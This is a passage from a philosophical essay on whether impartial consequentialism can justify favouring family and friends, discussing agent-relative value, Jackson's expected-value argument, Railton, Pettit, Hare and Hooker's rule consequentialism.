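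Smith proposed that when I judge an outcome to be good, I am judging, very roughly, that I would want it if my preferences were fully informed, coherent and unified. "Good" is therefore implicitly relative to the person judging, so I judge the outcome to be good-relative-to-me and you judge it to be good-relative-to-you.

As Hammerton points out, the subscripts alone don't make the rankings differ. If everyone's idealised preferences were the same, everyone would have the same ranking, and Nadia would have no special reason to favour her son. Smith's account supports partiality only if a fully informed and coherent Nadia would still care more about her son's gain than about the girl's. It seems likely that she would, but a utilitarian could say that her preference for her son would weaken as she became more coherent.

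### Schroeder's objection

Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, argues that these philosophers have not earned the right to use the word "good". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Giving each agent her own ranking settles the form of the theory, but not what the rankings are rankings *of*.
2. If "good relative to" is only a label for whatever the theory needs, the theory is no more attractive with the word "good" in it than with any other word.
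3. So the theory can claim the attractions of consequentialism only if we have some grasp of "good relative to" that does not come from the theory.
4. Ordinary talk of what is good, good for someone, or good from someone's point of view does not give us this grasp.
5. Nor does any established philosophical distinction between relative and neutral value.
6. So its defenders have not shown that the theory has the attractions of consequentialism.

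Schroeder illustrates the point about labels with an invented theory, "Agent-Relative Orangeology", on which each agent should bring about the most of what is orange-relative-to her. If "good relative to" is merely a technical term, Orangeology is the same theory under another name, and nobody would think that Orangeology makes Kimbo's choice less puzzling.

"Good for" is a clear phrase in ordinary English. Schroeder's example is a tax policy that is good for Dick Cheney's pals without being good. But "good for" does not mean "good relative to", because special obligations often require sacrifices. If a mother risks drowning to save her son, the theory implies that this is best relative to her, though it may well be bad for her. "Good for" also applies to things that are not agents, as when rain is good for trees.

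"From Kimbo's point of view, his daughter's death would be worse" sounds more promising, but in ordinary English it normally reports how things seem to Kimbo, and he may be wrong. If two deaths are in fact worse than one, the theory would be justifying his partiality by a mistake about value. Schroeder traces the philosophers' distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral value to Nagel, who moved from two kinds of *reasons* to two kinds of *value* because he took every reason to be a reason to promote something. Somebody who doubts that there is agent-relative value has no reason to accept that step.

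One might still accept "good relative to" because of what it explains, as physicists accepted electrons. Schroeder allows this in principle, but asks whether agent-relative consequentialism really captures Portmore's idea that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible. He thinks most people take this idea to imply that there is *one* ranking of outcomes such that everyone may always bring about the outcome at the top. Agent-relative consequentialism denies that there is such a ranking. Its defenders can accept the sentence by giving it a new meaning, but that is not the same as accepting the original idea.

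The obvious reinterpretation, on which "best" means "best relative to the speaker" just as "here" means the place where the speaker is, makes matters worse. When Nadia says that everyone may always do what is best, she then means that everyone may always do what is best relative to *Nadia*. But the theory requires Owen to help his daughter, which is not best relative to Nadia, so her sentence is false. Schroeder (2006) had already used this point against Portmore in *Not So Promising After All*.

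Schroeder also denies that the theory is simple. A traditional list of duties needs one entry saying that parents must not neglect their children, whereas the agent-relative consequentialist needs separate claims about what is bad relative to Nadia, to Owen, and to every other parent. This part of the argument seems weaker because the weighting formula covers all parents at once, although Schroeder can still ask why the same pattern should hold for everyone if each ranking is a separate fact.

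### Ordinary judgements and fitting preferences

Some philosophers reply that we do have an ordinary grasp of agent-relative value. In one of Hammerton's examples, a parent rescues two children she doesn't know from a flood instead of her own child. A critic might say that, from her position as a parent, she should have seen that her child's drowning was worse. This is moral blame, not a claim that she harmed her own interests. In Cullity's more everyday example, my daughter and your son compete for a job and my daughter gets it. I will naturally think this a good outcome, and you may not. These examples show that talk of agent-relative value is not bizarre. But the critic may only mean that the parent should have *cared* more about her own child, and Regan can accept that.

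Another approach explains agent-relative value in terms of how much it is fitting for each person to care. On the "fittingness" analysis, an outcome is valuable if and only if it is fitting to desire it. It seems fitting for Nadia, but not for a bystander, to want her son's gain more than Owen's daughter's. If so, her son's gain is better relative to Nadia but not relative to the bystander. This would answer Regan's complaint that he could understand only the idea that the father ought to care more. Portmore and Smith both defend agent-relative value in this way. Because they can give independent reasons for accepting the analysis, "good relative to" is more than a label.

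Schroeder anticipated this reply. If all value depends on what it is fitting for someone to want, then an outcome is neutrally good only if it is good relative to everyone. Suppose saving the two strangers is neutrally better, but saving Kimbo's daughter is better relative to him. Since "neutrally better" means better relative to everyone, including Kimbo, saving the strangers would be both better and worse relative to him, which is impossible.

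Two later papers offer ways out. Jussi Suikkanen suggested in 2009 that "neutrally better" means better relative to an impartial spectator, whose fitting preferences may differ from Kimbo's. In the same year, Smith distinguished between the neutral and relative features that make an outcome good. If a child narrowly escapes a falling tree, everyone can be glad that *someone* has escaped serious injury, while her father can also be glad that *his child* has. In Kimbo's case, the neutral features favour saving the two strangers, but the relative feature, that the other child is his, can outweigh them in his ranking. Either reply removes the contradiction, but neither shows that it is fitting for Kimbo to prefer his daughter's survival to that of two other children, and a utilitarian who accepts the fittingness analysis can deny that it is.

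*Good, Good For, and Good Relative To* (2016) agrees with Schroeder that "good relative to" differs from "good for", but defends the reading he rejected, on which it means good from the person's point of view. The paper proposes that a person's favourable and unfavourable attitudes determine this point of view. This creates a problem for partialists, because a father who feels nothing for his son may have no attitudes that make the boy's gain better relative to him, yet he is the parent who most needs to be told that he has a special obligation. Partialists would do better to say, as the fittingness analysis does, that relative value depends on the attitudes a person *should* have.

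Even if agent-relative value exists, it may not be fundamental. *An argument for agent-neutral value* (2007) argues that every agent-relative feature that makes something valuable has an agent-neutral counterpart that explains it. If so, relative value exists only if neutral value does. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat all value as relative, but someone like Smith already accepts both kinds of value-making feature. The claim that the neutral features explain the relative ones is more troublesome for him.

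Hammerton argues instead from common-sense duties. Mark can either give his daughter the care she needs now, or fail to do so now in order to give her more of the care she needs later. If these are his only options, it seems he should choose whichever gives her more care overall. So Mark should maximise his care for his daughter, though, like Maria, he should not neglect her to reform other parents. Hammerton adds that if morality requires someone to maximise a quantity, that quantity has moral value, since it would be odd to have to produce as much as possible of something worthless. He concludes that Mark's care for his daughter has value relative to Mark.

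This argument does not depend on any particular use of the word "good", so it avoids much of Schroeder's objection. But a partialist who doesn't believe in agent-relative value can accept that Mark's care is valuable and hold that its value is neutral. On this view, Mark has to maximise his own care because he owes it to his daughter, not because it has a special value relative to him. The premise establishes that the quantity has value, but not whether that value is agent-relative or neutral.

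### Löschke's alternative: neutral value and different responses

In *Agent-Relative Reasons as Second-Order Value Responses*, Löschke (2020) tries to explain agent-relative reasons without agent-relative value. He assumes that value explains our reasons and that all value is neutral. On this view, the well-being of Nadia's son is neutrally valuable, and caring about it is an appropriate response. Nadia's caring is itself neutrally valuable, so a bystander can also recognise that it is good, but the response is Nadia's own, not the bystander's. According to Löschke, a person who acts on an agent-relative reason is responding appropriately to the neutral value of her own appropriate response to something of neutral value.

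If the only appropriate response to value were to produce as much of it as possible, there would be no agent-relative reason here, and Maria would have to neglect her daughter to reform the two other parents. So Löschke's account works only if the value of one's own response calls for something other than adding it to everyone else's. Many people think something like this about promises. I can recognise that your keeping your promise is as valuable as my keeping mine, and still think that I have to keep mine. But this is close to what the partialist was trying to explain, and a utilitarian will ask why it matters so much that the response is mine.

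An earlier paper, *Relationships as indirect intensifiers* (Löschke 2018), addresses the apparent conflict between the equal moral worth of all persons and associative duties. The usual solution is that a relationship gives us an additional reason to benefit the people we love, whereas an intensifier strengthens an existing reason. The boy's need would be a reason for anyone to help him, and Nadia's relationship with him would indirectly strengthen that reason for her. In the worked example, the multiplier of 2 would then apply to Nadia's reason and not to the value of her son's gain, which would still be 10 for everyone.

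Löschke and Smith can therefore agree that Nadia should respond to her son's gain differently from a bystander. If value depends on which responses are fitting, as Smith thinks, this difference makes the outcome better relative to her, and she promotes the good by helping her son. If value determines which responses are fitting, as Löschke thinks, Nadia brings about less good by helping her son than she would by helping Owen's daughter, so she needs some other justification for helping him.

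## Why an impartial agent would often help those close to her

A utilitarian who counts Nadia's son and Owen's daughter equally may still advise Nadia to help her son. In the worked example she knew exactly how much each child would gain, but people rarely know that. Nadia probably has a good idea of what would help her son and only a vague one of what would help a girl she has met twice. She lives with him, so she can help at once and see whether the help is working. He also needs some things that only she can give him, such as his mother's attention. The act likely to do the most good will therefore often be one that helps her son.

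This argument is the simplest way to derive partiality from impartial utility. It applies to one act at a time and needs no special rule about families. On each occasion Nadia does whatever she expects will do the most good, and she favours her son only if that act happens to favour him.

### Adam Smith and Sidgwick

Adam Smith set out the main premises in a part of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that he added for the 1790 edition, where he discusses the order in which nature recommends people to our care. Each person comes first in his own care, since he is "fitter and abler to take care of himself than of any other person". Next come the members of his household, whose happiness his conduct usually affects most. He also "knows better how every thing is likely to affect them". Smith thought that this closeness came from living together and that the "force of blood" existed only in tragedies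 and romances, so he complained that sending boys away to distant schools damaged family life.

Adam Smith wrote that the wisdom that designed human affections seems to have judged that mankind would do best if each person attended mainly to the part of it "most within the sphere both of his abilities and of his understanding". He was discussing love of one's country, but the reasoning applies equally well to families. Smith was not a utilitarian. He was explaining why we have the affections we do, and he left the care of universal happiness to God.

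Sidgwick gave the argument a utilitarian form in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He holds that, from the point of view of the Universe, one person's good matters no more than another's unless there are "special grounds for believing that more good is likely to be realised" in one case than in the other. Knowing someone well can be such a ground. He later observes that most people, "from limitation either of power or knowledge", can do much good only to a very few others, and infers that their strongest benevolent impulses should be similarly limited.

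Jeske (2020), in *Consequentialism and Partiality*, describes Mill and Sidgwick as recommending partial behaviour as a rule of thumb because it is a good strategy for maximising value. Because a rule of thumb only summarises what separate estimates would usually show, someone with better information about a particular case should set it aside.

### Jackson's argument from expected value

Frank Jackson gave the best-known modern version of this argument in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). He was replying to the complaint, which he traced to Bernard Williams, that consequentialism leaves no proper place for the people we love. His reply depends on an account of what makes an act right, which he supports with a medical example.

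Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Clearly she ought to give him drug A. Yet she knows that either B or C would have the best outcome. If the right act were the one that would in fact turn out best, Jill could be certain that giving A was wrong.

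Jackson concludes that the right act is the one with the greatest expected value, given what the agent believes when she acts:

EV(*A*) = Σ*ᵢ* P(*O*ᵢ | *A*) × V(*O*ᵢ)

To find an act's expected value, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it if she does the act, then add the results. Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8, and John's death is worth −1,000. Drug A has an expected value of nearly 8. Drugs B and C each have an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1,000) = −495.

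Jill does not have to do this sum. Heydari Fard (2018) explains in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* that Jackson allows that she may choose a drug spontaneously and still choose rightly, because she can have beliefs without reviewing them before she acts.

Not all consequentialists accept the conclusion. G. E. Moore held that we ought to do what will actually have the best results. *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do* (2008) reports that many philosophers think Jackson's example settles the matter against Moore, but defends a compromise, on which we ought to *do* what maximises actual value and ought to *try* to do what maximises expected value. Parfit's *What We Together Do* (1988) likewise distinguishes objective from subjective rightness. These views give much the same guidance to someone deciding whom to help, because she can aim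 at the actual best only by relying on her beliefs about what it is.

The formula allows partial conduct without changing the values. For a utilitarian, V is the same for every agent, but the probabilities P are the agent's own. A father and a stranger who care equally about all children may therefore have to act differently, because they know different things and can bring about different things. According to Jackson, the agent's character matters too, since it affects how likely she is to bring about a good result. Much of what is worth doing for someone takes many acts over a long time. A man who resolves to teach his daughter to read will probably keep at it for months, but he may be less confident that he would do the same for a child across town.

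Jackson compares the situation with policing a large crowd at a football match. The person in charge could tell officers to roam and help wherever they can, or make each one responsible for a section of the crowd. The second plan may well work better, because an officer who stays in one place gets to know the people there and can spot trouble early. Each officer concentrates on a few people as a way of looking after the whole crowd, without assuming that those few matter more than the rest.

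The comparison works well for parents on the same street. A 2003 post on Crooked Timber, a blog run by academics, describes two children at very mild risk of drowning while their parents stand on the shore. It argues that there is some merit in a world where each parent rescues her own child. If each parent picked a child at random, both would swim to the same child half the time. If a mother expects the other parent to go to his own child, she does the most good by going to hers. However, the post calls Jackson's claims about the moral efficiency of looking after one's own "bold", and appeals to the kind of world a person would choose without knowing who they would be in it, rather than to usefulness.

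The claims are bold mainly because nobody has spread families' resources as a sensible commander spreads police officers. Some children have two rich parents and four grandparents, and others have an exhausted aunt. A commander who found ten officers standing in a quiet section and none in a section where people were being crushed would move some of them. An officer who noticed this himself, and who could get there in time, would have the same reason to go. (Robert Goodin, who treats special duties as responsibilities that society assigns for everyone's benefit, has an answer to part of this problem, but it depends on institutions and not on separate acts.)

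### A gift to a friend or to a stranger

Suppose Leila has one gift to give and counts her friend's well-being and a stranger's equally. The gift would be worth 10 to her friend or 12 to the stranger if it met the recipient's need, and nothing if it didn't. She is 90 per cent sure that she has understood her friend's need, but only 50 per cent sure about the stranger's.

| Chance that the gift meets the stranger's need | Expected value of giving to the stranger | Expected value of giving to the friend | Better gift |
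|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Friend |
| 70% | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | 9 | Friend |
| 75% | 0.75 × 12 = 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 80% | 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 | 9 | Stranger |
| 90% | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 9 | Stranger |

If a gift to the stranger has a 50 per cent chance of success, Leila ought to give to her friend, although the stranger would gain more from a successful gift. She gives her friend's good no extra weight, but her better knowledge has the same effect as a multiplier of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, so an observer who saw only her choice might think otherwise. Unlike the weight of 2 that Nadia's ranking gave to her son, this multiplier changes with the evidence. It falls to 1.2 when the stranger's chance rises to 75 per cent, which is just enough to cancel his larger gain, and to 1 at 90 per cent.

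Leila can raise the stranger's chance through her own effort. Suppose she could find out for certain, before giving, whether the gift would meet his need. Half the time she would learn that it would, and would do 12 units of good by giving to him. The rest of the time she would give to her friend, with an expected value of 9. The expected value of inquiring first is (0.5 × 12) + (0.5 × 9) = 10.5, which is 1.5 more than that of giving to her friend straight away. By the impartial standard, she should make a phone call if that would settle the question, but she should probably not spend weeks on research.

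This limit matters because Jackson's formula uses the probabilities that the agent actually accepts. In *The Demands of Consequentialism*, Mulgan (1994) distinguishes theories that use such subjective probabilities from those that use objective ones. On the subjective version, an uncle who is wrongly certain that his nephew wants a trumpet acts rightly in buying him one. A man who has never taken any interest in people outside his family, and so thinks he could do nothing useful for them, also acts rightly in not helping them. Heydari Fard objects more generally that a decision can be rational by this standard and still deserve blame, as when a woman infers from crime statistics that the Black person in the room probably stole her watch.

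A defender of expected value can at least reply that failing to learn about strangers is also conduct that can be judged by its expected value. A man who takes no interest in strangers had many easy chances to learn more about them, and he presumably knew that their needs might be great. By this standard, his gift to someone close to him may be excusable given what he knew when he made it, even though he was wrong to spend years not learning more. Someone who honestly believed there was nothing to find out does seem excusable on this view.

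### When the agent knows that the stranger would gain more

Jackson's argument depends on the agent's ignorance about how much strangers would benefit. In a volume on Jackson's philosophy, Michael Smith gives the example of Bloggs, who believes that the stranger would gain more from the $100 than the child would (11 units to 10, on the earlier figures). On Jackson's account, Bloggs therefore ought to give the money to the stranger, whether or not his belief is true.

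Jackson's defender might answer that real parents are almost never in this position. When the gains are as close as 10 and 11, a small doubt about the larger one is enough to change what Bloggs should do. If the child's gain is certain, Bloggs should give the money to his child unless he is more than 91 per cent sure (10 ÷ 11) that the stranger would get the larger benefit. Few people are that sure about a stranger, so in practice the argument probably justifies most small favours to one's children.

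The example still shows that the argument does not explain why people approve of Bloggs favouring his child. If they approved only because he knew her needs better, their approval should weaken as he learned more about the stranger. For most people it doesn't, at least while the stakes are this small. A doctor may know exactly what a patient would do with $100 and have only a hazy idea of what her own teenage son would do with it, but hardly anyone would expect her to give the money to the patient. Many people know their colleagues better than they know their brothers and still think they owe their brothers more.

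Another difficulty in Bloggs's case is that the benefit is whatever the recipient would buy with the money, so the giver does not have to know what the recipient needs. Adam Smith's point that people are best fitted to look after themselves then counts against partiality, because someone who gives cash to a stranger can rely on the stranger's knowledge of his own needs and has to know only that he is badly off.

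### Charities and distant strangers

Bloggs is certain about the stranger because a philosopher stipulated it. Mulgan offers a more ordinary case. Affluent, who already gives a good deal to charity, has enough money to donate to a reputable international aid organisation or to pay for her children's music lessons, but not both. She buys the lessons because she loves her children, though she knows the money would have done far more good at the charity.

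Consequentialists have often said that choices like Affluent's are rare, because we know so little about distant people that we are unlikely to do more good by giving to them than by spending the money closer to home. Mulgan finds this argument in Mill, Sidgwick and Jackson, but rejects it because he thinks it "fairly obvious" that the best modern aid agencies will do more good with our money than we could do with it in our own privileged circles.

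He gives no figures, but the reply seems right. A parent who lives with her child knows what the child needs and is there to provide it. An aid agency gives a donor the same advantages, because its staff know what people need and are there to help. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell now publish estimates of what donations achieve, so the donor need not judge the agencies herself. Mill could say in 1863 that very few people had the power to benefit the public on a large scale, but now anyone with some spare money and a bank account can help people on another continent.

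Considerable doubt about the agencies would not save the argument either. Aid sometimes fails, and a parent can check on a music lesson more easily than on a distribution of mosquito nets. But if Leila's stranger stood to gain 100 units instead of 12, a gift with only a 9 per cent chance of reaching him would have the same expected value as the gift to her friend. A defender of partial spending therefore has to show that distant aid is very unlikely to work, or that the gains are smaller than they appear. Chappell and Meissner allow in *The Special Obligations Objection* that the partiality utilitarians can endorse in practice may take a quite different form from common-sense partiality. Spending on comforts for children who already have plenty is an obvious place to expect a difference.

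### Help that depends on who gives it

The argument is much stronger for help that money cannot buy from somebody else. A friend who has listened to Leila for ten years can advise her about her marriage in an afternoon, while an equally kind stranger would need months to learn enough about her. Parents who live with a sick child notice at two in the morning that her breathing has changed. In these cases friends and family still know more and are better placed to help, and no charity could use their attention to the same effect elsewhere.

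Sometimes the relationship itself makes help more valuable. Chandler-Haines (2016), in *Acts and Consequences*, points out that help from a loved one produces more well-being than the same help from a stranger. Suppose two patients are in hospital and each has one friend who is free to visit. A visit from a friend is worth 8 units of well-being to a patient, and a visit from a stranger is worth 3. If the visitors go to their own friends, they produce 16 units in total, compared with 6 if they swap. This difference doesn't depend on the visitors knowing their friends' needs, and learning more about the other patient would not remove it, so Michael Smith's objection to arguments from ignorance does not apply to this premise.

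Even so, the impartial agent will not always visit her friend. If four people are already at the friend's bedside, a fifth may add 1 unit of good, while a patient down the corridor with no visitors would gain 3. A well-paid lawyer could work on Saturday and donate the fee, so an afternoon with her children competes with the same distant needs as the music lessons did. Chandler-Haines, who defends act consequentialism, declines to judge between neglecting one's closest loved ones and ignoring much worse suffering far away.

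The visitor's motive raises another difficulty. Jackson holds that she can simply want the patient to get better, without aiming to maximise expected value. But he also holds that her desires should rank outcomes as consequentialism does, so for a utilitarian she should want any other patient's equal recovery just as much. Her friend might reasonably be hurt to learn this, and might then get less out of the visit. If a friend's visit is worth 8 partly because a friend would come without first checking who else needed visiting, a person who reconsiders every afternoon which patient to visit may not be able to provide that value.

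Smith thinks consequentialism really troubles people because of something like the following worry. If enough of us always acted to maximise neutral value, he suggests, we would give up the projects that make our lives worth living, and all of us would end up worse off. In Parfit's terms, consequentialism would be "indirectly collectively self-defeating". Estimating the effects of each act more accurately will not remove this worry, because it is about what people would be like if they always acted on such estimates.

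## Dispositions, rules and assigned responsibilities

Many utilitarians grant that people would be badly off if everyone always tried to maximise impartial utility. They reply that impartial utility is a standard for judging motives and rules as well as acts, and that by this standard people ought to have motives and rules that favour their own family and friends. Such motives and rules are secondary norms, which are rules, roles or dispositions that people adopt because having them serves a more basic standard.

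Jackson's agent helps her son only when that act has the greatest expected value, but an agent with a secondary norm of caring for her son will sometimes help him even when she knows that another act would do more good. Defenders of such norms accept these losses because they think that people with the norm do more good over a lifetime, or across a whole society, than people without it.

### A world of pure do-gooders

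Parfit calls people pure do-gooders if they are always disposed to do whatever they believe would make the outcome best. If everyone were like this and nobody ever made a mistake, each person would always do the best act open to her, yet Parfit thinks the outcome would probably be worse than it might have been. Most of our happiness comes from acting on strong desires, including those involved in loving particular people and the desire to work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, because they would mostly be trying to improve the world as a whole.

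The outcome can be worse even if every act is the best available, because the loss comes from what people are like rather than from what they do. A mother who would leave her son's bedside for any slightly needier child may never have occasion to leave it, but he may still lack a mother who loves him in the ordinary way.

A theory is *indirectly collectively self-defeating* when its aims would be achieved less well if everyone always tried to achieve them than if people had certain other motives. Parfit assumes this is true of consequentialism but denies that it refutes the theory. If it would be worse for us all to be pure do-gooders, then consequentialism itself implies that it would be wrong to make ourselves so.

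Parfit thinks the assumption is probably true but offers little evidence for it. He claims only that a world of pure do-gooders would be worse than a world of people with the best motives humans could have, not that it would be worse than the actual world, with all its suffering and inequality. Those best motives may be a good deal less partial than the motives most people have now.

The assumption also doesn't settle how one person should live. Parfit knew that most people would go on loving their families whatever he did. A few pure do-gooders might then prevent a great deal of suffering, so it might be best for him to avoid close personal ties. A consequentialist needs a further premise to conclude that he should keep them. She could say that people who give up their ties usually end up doing less good, or that each person should have the motives or rules that would be best if everyone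 had them, whatever other people are actually like.

### Juan, Linda and the extra trip

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) relies mainly on a premise about what individual people are like. He begins with a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises the player to think less about his performance and devote himself to the game. The player comes to love tennis for its own sake and wins more often. If his play had got worse, he would have given up the experiment, so his wish to win still governs what he does, although he seldom thinks about it on court.

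Railton thinks a husband's motives can have the same structure. In his example, Juan says he loves his wife, Linda, and that doing things for her means a lot to him. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a relationship like theirs, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who had the most need. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out or lose touch. The point about burning out answers Parfit's 1983 question, since it applies to Juan even if nobody else changes.

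Juan meets what Railton calls a *counterfactual condition*. He ordinarily acts for Linda's sake and not in order to do what is right, but he would try to lead a different sort of life if he did not think his own was morally defensible. The condition concerns what he would do in other circumstances, so he can meet it even while thinking only about Linda. Railton calls such a person a "sophisticated consequentialist", someone committed to leading the life that does the most good but not to any particular way of making decisions.

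Railton lists several ordinary cases in which calculating the best option makes it harder to achieve. A timid employee may know that he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise. Someone who wants to deliberate for the best length of time must first decide how long to spend choosing that length, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. He will never begin unless some habit stops this regress.

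In the harder case, Juan and Linda live in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed and harried, so he makes an extra trip to see her. The fare could have gone to Oxfam, a charity, to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton stipulates that Juan knows digging the well would have done more good overall, even counting Linda's continued low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage.

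Railton says that Juan acted wrongly. But if Juan had the sort of character that would have led him to send the money, he would have been less devoted to Linda. He might then have become more cynical and self-centred, and done less good over his whole life. So Juan may be right to have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly do the wrong thing. Railton rejects the proposal that an act is right if it comes from the most useful kind of conscience, so on his view the impartial standard can support Juan's devotion even though the trip was wrong.

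The argument depends on whether Juan would in fact become cynical, and some people who give up close ties for a cause do not. Unlike a utilitarian, Railton also counts friendship, knowledge and autonomy as valuable in themselves. A utilitarian can defend Juan's devotion in the same way, but only by showing that it adds enough to people's well-being.

Choosing one's dispositions may also be harder than it sounds. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* argues that aiming at the best dispositions can be as self-defeating as aiming at the best acts, and for the same reasons. A man who sets out to fall in love because lovers do more good will probably fail. The tennis player shows that people can sometimes acquire a devotion on purpose. Parents have an easier task, because most of them already love their children and have to decide only whether to weaken that love.

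### Friendship as a reliable good

Philip Pettit, himself a consequentialist, has a further argument against deciding case by case. He thinks we can enjoy the good of friendship only if our friends would favour us across a range of possible circumstances, not only the actual ones. Suppose that whenever Leila needs help, Ann works out whose need is greatest, and by luck the answer is always Leila. Ann then does everything a friend does. But she would have helped Leila's neighbour instead if his need had been slightly greater, so on Pettit's view Leila does not have Ann as a friend.

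If this is right, a person who calculates what would do the most good on each occasion cannot supply the good of friendship, however accurate her calculations. She would have to be reliably disposed to favour her friend even when someone else would gain a little more. A consequentialist who thinks friendship is valuable therefore has a reason to want people to have this disposition.

The argument does not require friends to favour each other in every circumstance. Most people would still consider Ann a friend if she would miss lunch with Leila to pull a child out of a pond. People can therefore dispute how wide the range of circumstances must be, and a utilitarian would presumably want it only as wide as the value of friendship makes worthwhile.

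Railton's Juan has roughly the right kind of disposition, since he goes to Linda even when a stranger would gain more. But he would change his way of life if he came to think it morally indefensible. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that this condition, and not just the motive of promoting the good, makes consequentialists poor friends. They think the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. For instance, we would think differently of a warm and affectionate business partnership once we learned that either partner would leave if profits fell. Railton can reply that Juan's condition comes from his moral character, and that people often value their friends' willingness to ask whether they are living decently. Most of us would not want a husband who stayed loyal regardless of how his loyalty affected other people.

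### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

People also pass on partiality to their children as a set of principles. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) divided moral thinking into two levels. At the *intuitive* level, people apply fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as that one ought to keep promises. At the *critical* level, they consider a situation in full detail and look for a judgement they could accept in every exactly similar situation, including those in which they were in someone else's position. Hare thought that only a judgement that did the best overall for everyone involved would pass this test. Critical thinking would therefore lead to the same judgements as act utilitarianism.

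Someone with superhuman powers of thought, whom Hare calls an "archangel", could think critically all the time. Human beings cannot. They can learn only principles of limited complexity, and a useful principle has to apply to many situations that differ in detail. A person without learned principles would be like a driver who had to work out afresh at each moment what to do with the steering wheel. People under stress have no time for critical thinking. People also tend to "cook" it in their own interest, for example by persuading themselves that a convenient lie does much good and hardly any harm.

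These reasons do not all support partiality. A mother who calculates is more likely to exaggerate her own child's needs than a stranger's, so the danger of cooking the calculation is a reason to give her firm principles *against* favouritism, like those that apply to the professor on the hiring committee. Hare's points about learning and time give more support to family loyalty, because "look after your children" is easier to teach and quicker to apply than "look after whichever children would gain most".

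On Jeske's reading, Mill and Sidgwick treated partial behaviour as a rule of thumb. Hare thinks the phrase is "thoroughly misleading" for the moral principles he has in mind. A navigator uses a rule of thumb to save time and thought, and drops it without discomfort when he has a better method. But a well-brought-up person feels compunction when she breaks a moral principle, even if she is right to break it.

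Hare imagines that he has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river at Oxford. A lifelong friend from Australia then turns up for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges with his wife. Hare may decide, all things considered, that he ought to show his friend round, but he will still think he ought to keep his promise, and he believes a father who could break it without compunction would be a worse man. We can say that he ought to keep the promise, meaning that a good principle requires it, and also that he ought not to, meaning that critical thinking favours showing his friend round.

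McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objects that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare supposes, and that we often have no ready-made principle at all. People would then need critical thinking very often, so a theory meant to protect ordinary loyalties from calculation would bring calculation back into ordinary life. The objection has some force for families, where work, children, friends and ageing parents compete for the same time. Hare's best answer is probably that people can settle many such conflicts without critical thinking, using a trained sense of which principle matters more at the time. The father in Hare's example needs only to see that his friend rarely comes to Oxford and that he can easily move the picnic.

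### Hooker's ideal code

Hare and Railton both judge acts by their results. Hooker (2000), in *Ideal Code, Real World*, judges acts by rules and judges only the rules by their expected results. The best code is the one with the greatest expected value if nearly everyone internalises it. Driver (2002), reviewing the book, reports that Hooker gives some priority to the worst off, so this value is not quite impartial utility. She also reports that he subtracts all the costs of getting people to internalise the code.

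The burden of teaching a moral code matters a great deal for partiality. Suppose that a strictly impartial code would bring 100 units of well-being per person if people followed it, while a code that allowed them to favour their own families would bring 90. Teaching the impartial code might reduce well-being by 40 units per person, because teachers would have to work against strong affections and many parents would feel guilty all their lives. Teaching the partial code might reduce it by 10. The partial code is then better by 80 units to 60. The figures are invented, but they show how one code can be better to teach even though the world would be better if everyone obeyed another. The argument depends on human psychology, since the impartial code would be better to teach if affections were easy enough to redirect.

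An old objection is that any theory of this kind collapses into act consequentialism. Take the rule "care for your own child first". The results would apparently be better if everyone instead followed the rule "care for your own child first, unless you could do more good by helping someone else". We can keep adding such exceptions until the rule is to do the most good.

Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* explains why the argument fails even for theories that consider only universal compliance. When the effects of one person's act depend on what others do, everyone may be doing the best available act while the group does badly. For example, two neighbours might be able to lift a fallen tree off an injured man, but only together. If neither lifts, each is doing as much good as he can given what the other is doing, because lifting alone would achieve nothing. A rule requiring both to lift would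 do better. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that the best rules and act consequentialism coincide when *everyone* complies, and in fact many people do not.

Hooker's version has a further defence because it counts the effects of internalising a rule, not just of obeying it. People who had internalised the exception would keep looking for occasions to use it and would often misjudge them, and their children could not rely on them. The code should therefore contain few exceptions, though it might well contain some large and obvious ones.

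A theory that judges rules only by what would happen if everyone followed them runs into trouble when some people don't. Parfit points out that if everyone followed the rule "never use violence", the world would be peaceful, yet the rule would be disastrous where some people are murderers. Adding "unless someone else is violent first" does not help such a theory. If everyone follows the rule, nobody is ever violent first, so the exception never applies, and the rule would score equally well even if the exception told us to kill as many people as we can. Rules about children have the same problem. If every parent looked after her own child, a rule to rescue neglected children would almost never apply, so the theory could not explain why we need one.

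Hooker's solution is to evaluate codes on the assumption that about 90 per cent of people accept them. The remaining tenth would include parents who neglect their children, and a good code would have to specify who should step in. Podgorski reports that critics find this figure arbitrary, and notes that a percentage does not specify which people reject the code. If the wealthiest tenth ought to give half their income to charity, it matters a great deal whether they are the ones who refuse.

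Podgorski's own objection is that the theory judges what I should do here by what would happen in a world that I cannot bring about. He imagines two devices. One will produce endless good if everyone does a jumping jack at noon every day. The other will destroy the universe if some people do a jumping jack at noon but others do not. A theory based on universal compliance therefore requires me to jump, even though I know that most people will not and that my jump will destroy the universe. Podgorski argues that basing the theory on more realistic levels of acceptance does not solve the problem, because a device could respond to those levels instead.

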